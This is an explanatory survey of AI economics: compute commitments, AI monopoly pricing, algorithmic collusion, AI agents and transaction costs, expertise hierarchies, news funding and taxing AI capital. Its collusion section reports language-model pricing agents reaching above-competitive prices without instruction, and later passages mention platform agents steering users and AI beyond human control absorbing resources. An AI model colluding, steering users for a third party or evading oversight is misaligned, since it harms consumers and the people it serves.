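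Anthropic has responded by committing to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion of this is due by September 2027 and another $378 billion by the end of 2030. The $378 billion comes to about $116 billion a year, whereas Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026.

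Commitments on this scale favour concentration, since few newcomers could match them. They could also make competition fiercer. If demand is lower than expected, a company that has to pay for its data centres whether or not it uses them will accept almost any price above the cost of electricity, much as airlines cut fares to fill half-empty planes.

### A country that imports AI

Athey and Scott Morton examine what happens if a foreign monopolist sells AI to a country that makes none. The country has two sectors, and neither trades with the rest of the world. In one sector, many firms sell slightly different products and can use AI. The other sector cannot use it. Before AI, both sectors employ skilled and unskilled workers. A firm that adopts AI no longer needs any unskilled workers.

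Displaced workers can suffer twice, which Athey and Scott Morton call "double harm":

1. Firms adopt AI, and their unskilled workers crowd into the other sector. Each extra worker there adds less than the one before, so the unskilled wage falls.
2. The monopolist charges high fees. Goods made with AI become more expensive, but the firms that make them do not rehire anyone.

In many older models, a higher price for a labour-saving machine helps the workers it displaced, because firms switch some work back to them. In this model, adoption is all or nothing, so a moderate rise in the price of AI only raises the prices workers pay for goods. Their jobs would come back only if the price of AI rose so far that firms stopped using it.

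The monopolist can charge a fee for each unit of use and a fee for access. In textbook models, a monopolist prefers access fees because they raise money without discouraging use. In this model, an access fee also drives some firms out of business, which leaves consumers with less variety, so the monopolist generally charges both fees. If a regulator caps only one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

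What limits the fees is each firm's option of returning to its old method, which has become cheaper because unskilled wages have fallen. If the monopolist charges the most that firms will accept,

m = m_old × (F/(F+φ))^(1/(σ−1))

where m is the cost of making one unit with AI, m_old is the cost with the old method at the new wages, F is a firm's fixed cost without AI, φ is the access fee and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the firms' products. Combining this with Athey and Scott Morton's equation for welfare gives

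real income with AI / real income without AI = (m_before/m_old)^α × (Y/Y_before)^(1+α/(σ−1))

where α is the share of spending on goods from the AI-using sector and Y is national income measured in the other sector's goods. The cost of production with AI has dropped out of the equation. Consumers still gain from cheaper production, but only as far as lower wages have made the old method cheaper. This is the same result as in the example, where the monopolist cut its price to 79 only because displaced workers would accept 80.

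Suppose α is one half and σ is 3. If the cost of the old method and national income both fall by 10 percent, real income falls by about 8 percent. The country would have been better off without AI, even though every firm that adopted it made a sensible choice.

The result needs several assumptions:

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| AI fees go abroad | Domestic owners earn the profits, and the country can spend or redistribute them |
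| The seller has no effective competitor | Both fees fall, which removes most of the second harm |
| Firms with AI need no unskilled workers | These firms hire more people as they grow |
| Displaced workers crowd into work where each adds less | Productive jobs in care or teaching reduce the first harm |
| Firms with AI do not export | Foreign sales could support jobs, unless worldwide adoption lowers export prices |

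The first assumption is realistic for most countries. The second does not describe the market of 2026, in which several companies sell strong models and open models limit what they can charge. Small countries may, however, have fewer suppliers that adapt products to their language and laws. Competition would not remove the first harm, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest combining competition with policies that make displaced workers more productive elsewhere, such as training and more public spending on health care and education. They also acknowledge that regulators who cut AI companies' profits too far might discourage investment in better models.

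### Pricing algorithms and collusion

Even if AI is cheap, the firms that buy it might use it to keep their prices high. Agrawal and colleagues warn that AI agents might allow collusion on an unprecedented scale. Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, but algorithms might learn to avoid price wars without any agreement.

Experiments on this question usually put simulated sellers in a repeated pricing game. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a common demand function, in which seller i sells

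Q_i = exp((a − p_i)/μ) / [Σ exp((a − p_j)/μ) + exp(a_0/μ)]

Here p_i is the seller's price, the sum covers all sellers, a is the appeal of the product and a_0 is the appeal of buying nothing. A higher μ means buyers respond less to price. The table shows two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, when a = 2, a_0 = 0 and μ = 0.25.

| Behaviour | Price | Profit per seller in each round |
|---|---|---|
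| Both compete | 1.47 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the joint monopoly price | 1.93 | 0.337 |
| One undercuts the other | 1.66 against 1.93 | 0.412 and 0.201 |

A seller that undercuts gains less than 0.08 in that round. If its rival responds by competing from then on, the seller loses more than 0.11 in every later round, so a patient seller keeps its price high. Collusion is harder with more sellers. With four, a seller that undercuts gains 0.15 in that round and loses 0.12 in every later round.

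Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2020. Their algorithms started with no information about the market and learned by trial and error. Two algorithms typically earned most of the extra profit that a joint monopoly would earn, and four earned a little over half. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. That response is important evidence of collusion, because prices can also be high when algorithms have failed to learn how to compete.

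Language models need fewer rounds to learn to set high prices than earlier algorithms did, because their training data already includes a good deal about business. The earlier algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made the danger of collusion seem remote. In a 2024 experiment, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that two agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude. Small changes to the instructions altered the prices considerably.

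Firms may have good reason to adopt such agents. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that language models can earn their owners higher profits when they compete against standard learning algorithms. But these agents do not always perform well in markets. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put them in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and found that prices approached the competitive level more slowly than with people, or never reached it. Some high prices in pricing games may also be mistakes. Better models would correct those mistakes, but they might make real collusion more stable.

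The experiments leave out much of what makes collusion difficult. Real sellers have different costs, demand changes without warning, and high prices attract new competitors. Many experiments also give every seller the same model, which makes coordination easier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) more realistically gives each of four firms a model from a different provider, though it uses each provider's cheapest model. Large buyers could also use their own AI agents to compare offers and bargain.

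Field evidence suggests that pricing algorithms can learn to collude, at least in small local markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The rise began about a year after adoption, which is consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how they set prices. Collusion is also unusually easy in petrol, because the product is nearly identical everywhere and stations can see each other's prices immediately.

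## Firms, AI agents and information

The pricing software at a petrol station takes over one decision inside an existing firm. AI agents, which can search, negotiate and pay on someone's behalf, might also change which work firms do for themselves. Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist, since a manager could in principle buy every hour of work on the market. His answer was that buyers on a market have to find out prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. A firm avoids some of these costs by employing people, but then it has to supervise its employees.

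Lower coordination costs can make firms smaller or larger. Suppose a bank needs surveyors' reports. An outside surveyor charges $90 per report, and finding and checking one costs the bank another $30. An employee costs $100 per report plus $15 of supervision, so the bank employs its own surveyors. If AI cuts the cost of finding and checking outside reports by 80 percent, buying a report costs $96 and the bank closes its survey department. If AI cuts only the cost of supervision by 80 percent, an employee's report costs $103 and the department stays. If both costs fall by 80 percent, the bank buys its reports, because the outside surveyor charges less for the work itself.

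### One purchase by an AI agent

In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that AI agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, because these are often the costs of human labour. The "singularity" is the point at which transaction costs approach zero.

Suppose a family wants to rent a seaside house for a week. Prices for similar houses are spread evenly between $1,000 and $1,500. If the family asks n owners for a price, the lowest it finds will average $1,000 + $500/(n+1). When each enquiry takes $20 worth of the family's time, it does best to ask four owners. An agent that can make an enquiry for 5 cents should ask 99. The table assumes that there are as many owners as families, that owners don't change their prices, and that each reply takes $2 worth of an owner's time.

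| Who searches | Enquiries per family | Average price | Family's search cost | Owner's cost of replying | Total transaction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | $1,100 | $80 | $8 | $88 |
| Families' agents | 99 | $1,005 | $5 | $198 | $203 |
| Families' agents, with a $2 fee per enquiry | 15 | $1,031 | $1 | $30 | $31 |
| Agents on both sides | 99 | $1,005 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

The lower price helps the family exactly as much as it hurts the owner, so the last column measures waste. When only families have agents, transaction costs more than double, even though each family was right to use one. Employers already face this kind of congestion from AI-written job applications. A fee per enquiry removes most of the congestion, and because the fee is paid to the owner, it isn't part of the total. The internet company Cloudflare has introduced a similar system that lets websites charge AI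 agents for reading their pages.

Bargaining also gets cheaper, since an AI agent can negotiate with dozens of owners for months without taking up anyone's time. But if agents with more compute negotiate better, both sides may spend heavily on compute just to divide the same gain.

Some other costs could rise. Owners can write listings designed to mislead agents, or hide the cleaning fee better. Price differences largely survived the internet, which many economists had expected to eliminate them. Fraudsters can also fake houses and families at almost no cost, so both sides need better proof of identity. The rental platform may block an agent that the family brings, and an agent that the platform supplies may steer the family towards houses that suit the platform. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect open, which seems right because their case is strong for search but much weaker for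 trust.

Trust depends partly on the law. If the agent books the wrong house, a court has to decide whether the family, the platform or the agent's developer pays. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh take up such questions in *An Economy of AI Agents*. According to Agrawal and colleagues' introduction to the NBER volume, the chapter argues for redesigning institutions, from contract law to market oversight, because agents act at superhuman speed and might get around rules that regulators designed around human psychology.

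### Experts and routine workers

Firms also exist to make good use of experts' time. In the theory of knowledge hierarchies, which Luis Garicano introduced in 2000, routine workers deal with ordinary problems and pass the hard ones to an expert, or "solver". A worker's knowledge z is the share of problems that he or she can solve alone. Each request for help takes a fraction h of the solver's time, so one solver can support

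n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers. At h = 0.5 and z = 0.5, that is four. If the solver can handle 90 percent of problems, the team solves 3.6 problems in the time that its five members, working separately, would solve 2.9.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this theory. Autonomous AI can do routine work and give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only give advice. The table applies the paper's wage equations to a population whose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with h = 0.5 and a solved problem worth 1. The basic AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and the advanced AI 85 percent.

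| Share of problems the person can solve | Wage before AI | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Advanced AI that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |

Basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable people because the best problem solvers stop helping them and supervise AI agents instead, so the least knowledgeable have to take their questions to someone less able. Advanced autonomous AI helps them because they can ask the AI, but it hurts people whose ability is close to the AI's. The most knowledgeable gain in both cases because AI does routine work for them cheaply.

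If AI can only advise, it doesn't compete for routine work, and its advice is free because some compute is left unused. A novice with such an adviser can solve 85 percent of problems and keeps all the value of solving them. Experts are worse off because fewer people need their help. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI because of the idle compute. A law requiring a person in every job would therefore reduce both output and inequality.

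This distinction may explain why the evidence on novices looks contradictory. Studies of AI assistants usually find that the least experienced workers gain most, yet the payroll data discussed earlier show young workers losing ground in exposed occupations. Ide and Talamàs point out that the assistants in those studies only gave advice, and that the results may not apply to AI that works alone. By late 2026 agents often finish long software tasks alone, so the autonomous columns are the better guide for software development. Radiology is closer to the last column. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, notes that AI had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, yet radiologists' wages and the demand for their work are at record highs, because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved.

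All the wages in the table hold only if there are more problems worth solving than people and AI agents together can attempt. If autonomous AI runs out of problems, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed. Garicano therefore asks what it costs to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt. This work includes specifying the job, supplying data and checking the result. Suppose an attempt by the AI is worth 0.85. If preparing a task costs 0.30, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and a unit of compute earns the remaining 0.55. Human time then also keeps its value because it saves compute. If preparation costs 0.90, nobody creates new tasks, and the AI takes the existing ones.

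### What a supply of geniuses is worth

The demand for hard problems matters even more in the model of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*. Routine workers answer questions by extrapolating from what people already know. Geniuses work out a new answer, at a cost that rises with the question's distance d from existing knowledge. The value of an answer is

- 1 − d/q from a routine worker, or nothing if d exceeds q
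- 1 − η × d² from a human genius
- 1 − η_AI × d² from an AI genius

where η and η_AI measure how quickly new answers get harder for people and for AI. The longest possible distance is 0.5. The table uses q = 0.25, η = 1 and η_AI = 3.

| Distance from existing knowledge | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
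| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses sends them questions at about the distance where routine workers begin to fail. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, the manager assigns the human geniuses to the most distant questions, where their lead over AI is largest. At first, routine workers keep their old questions. In the long run, AI replaces them completely if η_AI is at most 1/q². Since q is below 0.5, that limit is above 4, and any AI with η_AI below 4 can give a useful answer to every question. So in this model, an AI that can handle the whole range of questions eventually replaces all routine workers.

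That conclusion is too strong, because the model has no wages and no price for compute. At a distance of 0.01, the routine worker's answer is worth 0.96 and the AI's almost exactly 1, so keeping the routine worker would make sense if they cost slightly less than the AI.

The point about demand is more robust. If a firm asks only questions within 0.1 of what it knows, replacing routine workers with AI adds 0.19 per question on average. If it asks questions between 0.25 and 0.5 away, which it used to leave unanswered, AI adds 0.56. But most firms have arranged their work so that such questions never arise. An insurer that rejects every unusual risk has no use for a brilliant underwriter until it changes that policy. Wladawsky-Berger quotes a later essay in which Agrawal and Gans predict a "genius supply shock" to which society will probably adapt too slowly.

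### Whether AI weakens Hayek's case

If AI can answer any question, a head office might make decisions that it now leaves to people on the spot. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, hold that AI weakens this argument by turning local know-how into data that a firm can move and by letting the head office process far more of that data.

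Their model compares two ways of owning a chain of cafés. A manager who owns the café has a better bargaining position, and therefore more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. A headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them. As long as only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, central ownership of two cafés is certain to be better if

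λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort, and α is the fraction of the uncoordinated return that a manager could earn without headquarters. At α = 0.2, coordination has to raise the return by 60 percent. For N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N+1)/(N−1))

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed 6 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only 1.2 if it can follow them all. Firms have centralised for this reason before. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to instruct each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

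The argument has three main premises: machines can capture what local people know, the important knowledge moves from the branches to the centre, and coordination is worth more than the local effort it discourages. The second is the weakest. Goldfarb objects in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, while the manual already covers many local decisions. An independent café with AI could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and might not need to belong to one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards, but they expect firms to centralise where the branches depend heavily on one another, which is plausible for a delivery network but less so for cafés.

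Going from planning a firm to planning a whole economy is even harder. A café chain can look up the market prices of flour and rent, but a planner who had replaced the markets would not have those prices.

### Who produces the information

A manager who no longer owns the café has less reason to study the neighbourhood, and AI can copy only what somebody has found out. *The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) describes the same problem in the supply of news. It builds on a paradox that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If market prices reflected all available information, nobody could profit from collecting it, so nobody would pay to collect it.

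In their model, news producers earn money when people visit their sites, and AI reduces those visits. Suppose a newspaper spends $10,000 on an investigation that attracts 800,000 visits and earns 2 cents from each, or $16,000 in total. If AI answers half the readers directly, revenue falls to $8,000 and the newspaper drops the investigation. An invented story that costs $100 and attracts 50,000 visits still makes money after losing half of them. Truthful information therefore becomes scarcer, and misinformation makes up a larger share of what remains. AI also relays information more efficiently, but this helps little if there is less information to relay.

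This argument assumes that producers depend on visits, that AI answers replace those visits, that readers often can't tell true stories from false ones, and that AI companies don't pay enough for what they use. The last premise is the weakest, because law and technology can change it. If AI companies paid 1 cent for each of the 400,000 readers they answered, the newspaper would receive $12,000 and the investigation would go ahead. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet limit their result to a world without adequate regulation, including intellectual property protection. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Stiglitz linked the problem to AI companies not being made to pay for the material they scrape.

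Payment may be hard to enforce, though. An agent can imitate a human visitor, and each AI company would prefer its rivals to pay for the reporting they all use. AI might also make investigations cheaper. If the cost in the example fell below $8,000, the newspaper would publish even without payment. That could well happen for an investigation that is mostly reading documents, but is much less likely for one that depends on persuading a frightened employee to talk.

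## Public finance: taxes and transfers when labour's share falls

Governments in most advanced economies raise the bulk of their revenue from wages and tax income from capital more lightly. If AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, as many models of automation predict, revenue falls relative to GDP even if tax rates stay the same.

Suppose a country taxes labour income at 33 percent and capital income at 13 percent.

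| Revenue, as a percentage of GDP | Labour share 60% | Labour share 45% |
|---|---|---|
| From labour income | 19.80 | 14.85 |
| From capital income | 5.20 | 7.15 |
| Total | 25 | 22 |

The loss equals the fall in labour's share (15 points) times the gap between the two tax rates (20 percent). A country that taxed only wages would lose much more, with revenue falling from 25 to 18.75 percent of GDP.

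Tax revenue can fall relative to GDP and still rise in absolute terms. In the example, the government would collect as much as before if GDP were only 14 percent larger. If AI raised growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years, GDP would end up 34 percent larger than without AI, and revenue 18 percent higher. Voters have usually expected public services and benefits to keep up with the economy, and if they still do, the fall relative to GDP matters.

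Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, apply this reasoning to the American federal budget. In their most disruptive scenario, TFP grows one percentage point a year faster for 30 years, and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the government would collect about 15 percent of that income, compared with 25.9 percent if it came from these households' usual mix of work and investments. Federal debt after 30 years would be lower than official projections by 49 percent of GDP, instead of the 94 percent expected without the shift to capital. Even the smaller figure may be too optimistic, because in a milder scenario three quarters of the improvement comes from public spending growing more slowly than GDP, which Congress has rarely allowed for long.

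Raising taxes on wages can make up the difference only for a while. In the model of Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the most that a government can raise from wages is

maximum revenue / GDP = s / (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε is the percentage by which people work more when their after-tax pay rises by 1 percent. At ε = 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of GDP when labour's share is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and 18 percent when it is 20 percent. Once labour's share falls below about 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise a quarter of GDP, which is roughly what American governments collect now. Getting close to these maximums would also require tax rates of well over 70 percent.

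### From wages to consumption

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still do most of the consuming, so governments should tax consumption.

A steady consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25 percent consumption tax, $125 buys $100 worth of goods whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance, so both lose 20 percent of their purchasing power. As wages disappear, the government still collects the tax from people who live off their capital.

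A consumption tax leaves the reward for saving unchanged, because people who postpone their spending pay the same rate later. A tax on the return to capital reduces that reward, and the effect compounds. A dollar invested at 5 percent grows to $4.32 in 30 years. If the government takes 40 percent of the return each year, it grows to $2.43.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes with a tax on consumption would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. In the extreme case where nobody works and people differ only in how much capital they start with, the optimal rate in their model is almost unlimited. The government would distribute the revenue equally, and everyone would consume nearly the same amount. They treat this result as a guide to the direction of policy, since real consumption taxes encourage evasion and push people towards things the government cannot tax.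 For example, a tax on dishwashers encourages people to wash up by hand. If such problems limit the consumption tax rate, some tax on the ordinary return to capital becomes worthwhile.

These problems might justify different tax rates on different goods, an idea that most economists now reject for rich countries. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that this fine-tuning would matter much. Most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and tax relief on savings makes the American income tax work rather like a consumption tax for most households. Weinzierl expects the displacement of workers to be a much harder problem than changing the tax base. That is probably right as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces.

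### Taxing AI that reinvests its output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. They might build more data centres for their own purposes, or belong to a few owners who already consume as much as they want. A consumption tax then does not reach most of the economy, and the government has to tax AI capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

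In their model, the AI's capital would multiply by G each year if nobody taxed it (G = 1.2 means growth of 20 percent). The government takes a share τ of it every year for people to consume:

people's consumption = τ × G × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × K

People's welfare depends on the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling is worth the same to them. They value welfare next year at β times welfare this year. The best tax rate is then

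τ = 1 − β

If people discount the future by 4 percent a year, β is 0.96 and the tax is 4 percent.

The productivity of AI does not appear in this formula. The reason becomes clear from the logarithm of consumption in year t, counting from zero:

log τ + t × log(1 − τ) + (t + 1) × log G + log K₀

where K₀ is the AI's initial capital. Changing G adds the same amount whatever the tax rate, so it cannot affect which rate is best. Faster growth is a reason to leave more capital in place, but it also means people will be richer later and will need the extra growth less. With logarithms, the two effects cancel exactly.

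Patience, by contrast, greatly affects the choice of tax. A society with β = 0.99 would set the tax at 1 percent. Its people would at first consume a quarter as much as those in the less patient society, which sets a 4 percent tax, but would overtake them after 45 years.

The tax falls on the AI's whole capital stock, not just its income, so a low rate can take a large share of that income. A 4 percent levy takes 24 percent of the AI's net income if capital grows by 20 percent a year before tax, and 84 percent if it grows by 5 percent.

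The result also depends on the logarithm. Korinek and Lockwood give a more general formula in a footnote:

τ = 1 − β^θ × G^(θ−1)

where θ measures how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. The logarithm corresponds to θ = 1, but they consider values below one more realistic.

| Growth of AI capital before tax | Best tax at θ = 1 | Best tax at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 4.4% |
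| 20% | 4% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |

So under the assumptions they find most realistic, the tax on AI should be higher when AI is more productive, and it no longer depends only on patience.

Weinzierl asks why an AI outside human control would let people tax it, and the model does not explain this. The formula is more useful where people keep control. It could guide a government that taxes a few very rich owners, or a non-profit that runs an AI for everyone's benefit and has to decide how much to spend each year. Weinzierl adds that most countries already tax capital, whatever theorists recommend, and that doing so helps citizens accept the economic system as legitimate.

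According to the Brookings page for *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council when the paper appeared, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis. By September 2026 he was on the company's economics team.

### The case against taxing machines

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that a government should not tax the inputs firms use, even if it cares a great deal about equality. Economists call this the production efficiency theorem. In the surveyor example, a machine could write a valuation for $20, while the surveyor's time costs $30. A $15 tax on the machine would make the firm go back to the surveyor. The valuation would then use $10 more in resources, and the tax would raise nothing. The government could do better by letting the machine do the work and taxing the customers or the owners to compensate the surveyor.

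The theorem assumes that the government can compensate people by taxing different kinds of workers at different rates. Real tax offices cannot do this, because they see what people earn but not whether a machine could replace them. A robot tax can then help indirectly by raising the pay of routine workers relative to everyone else.

Most of the research on robot taxes explores this exception, and it generally supports small or temporary taxes. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) find that a government should tax robots only until the routine workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. Thuemmel (2023) finds that the best tax is positive, but that its benefits are small and become negligible as robots get cheaper. Costinot and Werning (2023) find that the best tax can fall as automation advances, even while inequality rises. A robot tax therefore seems better suited to helping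 one generation of workers than to raising revenue permanently.

Korinek and Lockwood summarise another argument for an exception, made by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If redistribution is costly, taxing machines that replace workers can encourage inventors to design machines that help workers instead. This works only while people still have valuable work for machines to help with, so the tax would achieve little once AI can do nearly everything.

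The existing tax system may also favour machines. Dynan and colleagues cite official estimates that the federal tax on an ordinary investment in new equipment will be about 6 percent, while abolishing payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. Taxing equipment more or labour less would reduce this distortion, up to a point. But payroll taxes pay for Social Security, the public pension system, which draws part of its political strength from people's feeling that they have earned their pensions by paying in.

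### The case against taxing capital

The usual argument against taxing capital is that workers end up paying. Suppose investors insist on a 5 percent return after tax, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year, and workers receive 60 percent of output. If the government introduces a 30 percent tax on the return, investors reduce investment until the return before tax reaches 7.1 percent. Capital per worker falls by 28 percent and the wage falls by 12 percent. Workers lose pay equal to 7.3 percent of the original output, while the tax raises only 6.2 percent, so they would be worse off even if the government gave them all the revenue.

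The example assumes that capital is supplied elastically, which is also why Caselli and Manning were optimistic about wages. If workers gain from better machines through investment, taxing investment reduces those gains.

The argument weakens if the supply of capital responds slowly. Chip factories take years to build, so a tax on scarce computing capacity might initially come mostly out of its owners' profits, though an announced tax would still discourage new factories. The argument also does not apply to rents, which are profits beyond what investors need to justify investing. Korinek and Lockwood's proof that replacing capital taxes can make everyone better off assumes that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power never changes, but AI would probably change their relative earning power.

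Under full automation, machines can do all the work, so extra capital no longer makes workers scarcer and taxing it does not lower wages in the way just described. But capital then drives growth directly, so discouraging investment reduces the growth rate itself. The economy in the earlier example invested half its output and grew by 15 percent a year. If a tax lowers investment to 45 percent of output, growth falls to 13 percent, and output after 20 years is 30 percent lower than it would have been. A society that rich might accept the loss, especially if the extra growth would have gone to a handful of owners.

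### Comparing the proposed taxes

| Proposal | What the government takes a share of | How a company might avoid it | What happens across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Machines that firms own | Classify the robot as ordinary equipment | Factories can move |
| Compute tax | Chips or data centres | Rent computing capacity elsewhere | Data can cross borders almost instantly |
| Token tax | Sales of AI output | Run an open model in-house | The tax applies where the customer is |
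| Profit tax | Company profits | Move patents and profits to a low-tax country | Profits move more easily than factories |
| Land tax | The value of unimproved land | Argue for a low valuation | Land cannot move |
| Windfall clause | Profits above an agreed level | Refuse to sign, or report lower profits | Depends on the contract |
| Public shareholding | Dividends and rising share prices | Difficult, since private owners want these too | The state can own foreign shares |

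Korinek and Lockwood recommend that in the first stage, governments tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt those that businesses use. A tax on a household's AI tutor is a consumption tax, whereas a tax on a laboratory's chips raises the cost of everything the laboratory helps to make. Taxes on compute and robots make more sense in the second stage, when governments have no easier way to tax AI's output.

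Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, favour a token tax, a surcharge on AI use at the point of sale. They argue that governments could enforce it through existing oversight of computing, and that it raises money where people use AI instead of where companies host it. Where the money is raised matters to countries that import AI, though their own customers may pay much of the tax through higher prices.

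A token tax would be hard to design. A fixed tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10 percent to the price of a service that costs $10 per million. If the price for the same level of ability falls to one cent per million, as it could within a few years at the recent pace, the tax would be a hundred times the price. Setting the tax as a percentage of the price avoids this problem, but it then works like an ordinary sales tax, which countries with a value-added tax already have.

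Profit taxes distort investment least when they fall on rents. One way to tax only rents is to let companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately and to refund the tax value of any loss. At a rate of 40 percent, the state in effect contributes $40 of every $100 invested and receives 40 percent of the proceeds. An investor who would have earned 5 percent without the tax still earns 5 percent on the other $60, so the tax does not change which investments are worth making.

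Without refunds for losses, the tax can discourage investment. If ten AI companies each spend $100 million, nine fail and one earns $1.1 billion, the average return is only 10 percent, even though the winner's excess profit looks enormous. If the government taxed the winner heavily and gave the losers nothing, few investors would fund the next ten. Monopoly profits of the kind described earlier are a better target, if the tax office can recognise them.

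Land is the safest tax base because taxing it cannot reduce its supply. Korinek and Lockwood suggest also taxing radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can reproduce, for the same reason. The supply of some of these is not completely fixed. For example, companies search harder for rare earths when they expect to keep the proceeds. Such taxes raise little now, but they could raise more if scarce resources come to limit growth.

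Windfall clauses are voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits. Signing one costs little while such profits seem unlikely, which makes the clauses attractive to companies but also weak. A company that has not signed can invest more than one that has, and a signatory has an incentive to interpret the profit threshold in its own favour when payment is due.

### Public ownership

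A government can hedge against a falling labour share by owning shares. Suppose a country's capital is worth two and a half years of output and a state fund owns a tenth of it. At a labour share of 60 percent, and after 5 percent annual depreciation, the fund earns 2.75 percent of GDP a year. If labour's share falls to 45 percent and the ratio of capital to output stays the same, the fund earns 4.25 percent. The gain would replace half of the tax revenue lost in the first example, which was 3 percent of GDP. But buying the shares would cost a quarter of GDP, and more if share prices already reflected the expected gains.

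Dynan and colleagues note that companies cannot avoid public ownership as easily as they avoid tax, since tax avoidance aims to leave more for shareholders, and the public would be one of them. Selling the public's shares might also be politically harder than cutting a tax rate. But a fund that borrows to buy shares magnifies its losses as well as its gains, and politicians might use it to favour particular firms. The fund could also miss much of the gain from AI if it bought only listed shares. Private firms hold 19 percent of American corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

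AI companies have also made such proposals. Futurism reports that OpenAI has suggested a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It criticises the company for preferring this to tested programmes such as unemployment insurance. Anthropic has published nine categories of policy ideas, without endorsing any as the best.

An alternative is universal basic capital, which gives each person assets. If people can sell them, some will sell too early or lose the money, but if they can't, the arrangement is closer to a state pension. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, separate such questions of control from how the state raises the money.

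### How much growth could compensate workers

*How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Tabarrok 2026) calculates how far labour's share could fall before workers as a group became poorer than they would have been without AI. Suppose GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, and workers would receive 60 percent of GDP. AI raises growth to 5 percent for ten years.

GDP without AI: 1.02^10 = 1.219

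GDP with AI: 1.05^10 = 1.629

Ratio: 1.629 / 1.219 = 1.336

Labour share that leaves workers' total income unchanged: 60 / 1.336 = 44.9 percent

At 10 percent growth, the share could fall to 28 percent. Tabarrok also calculates how much the government would have to transfer to workers in three scenarios, each loosely based on well-known commentators' views.

| Scenario | Growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
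|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces few workers and adds little to output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

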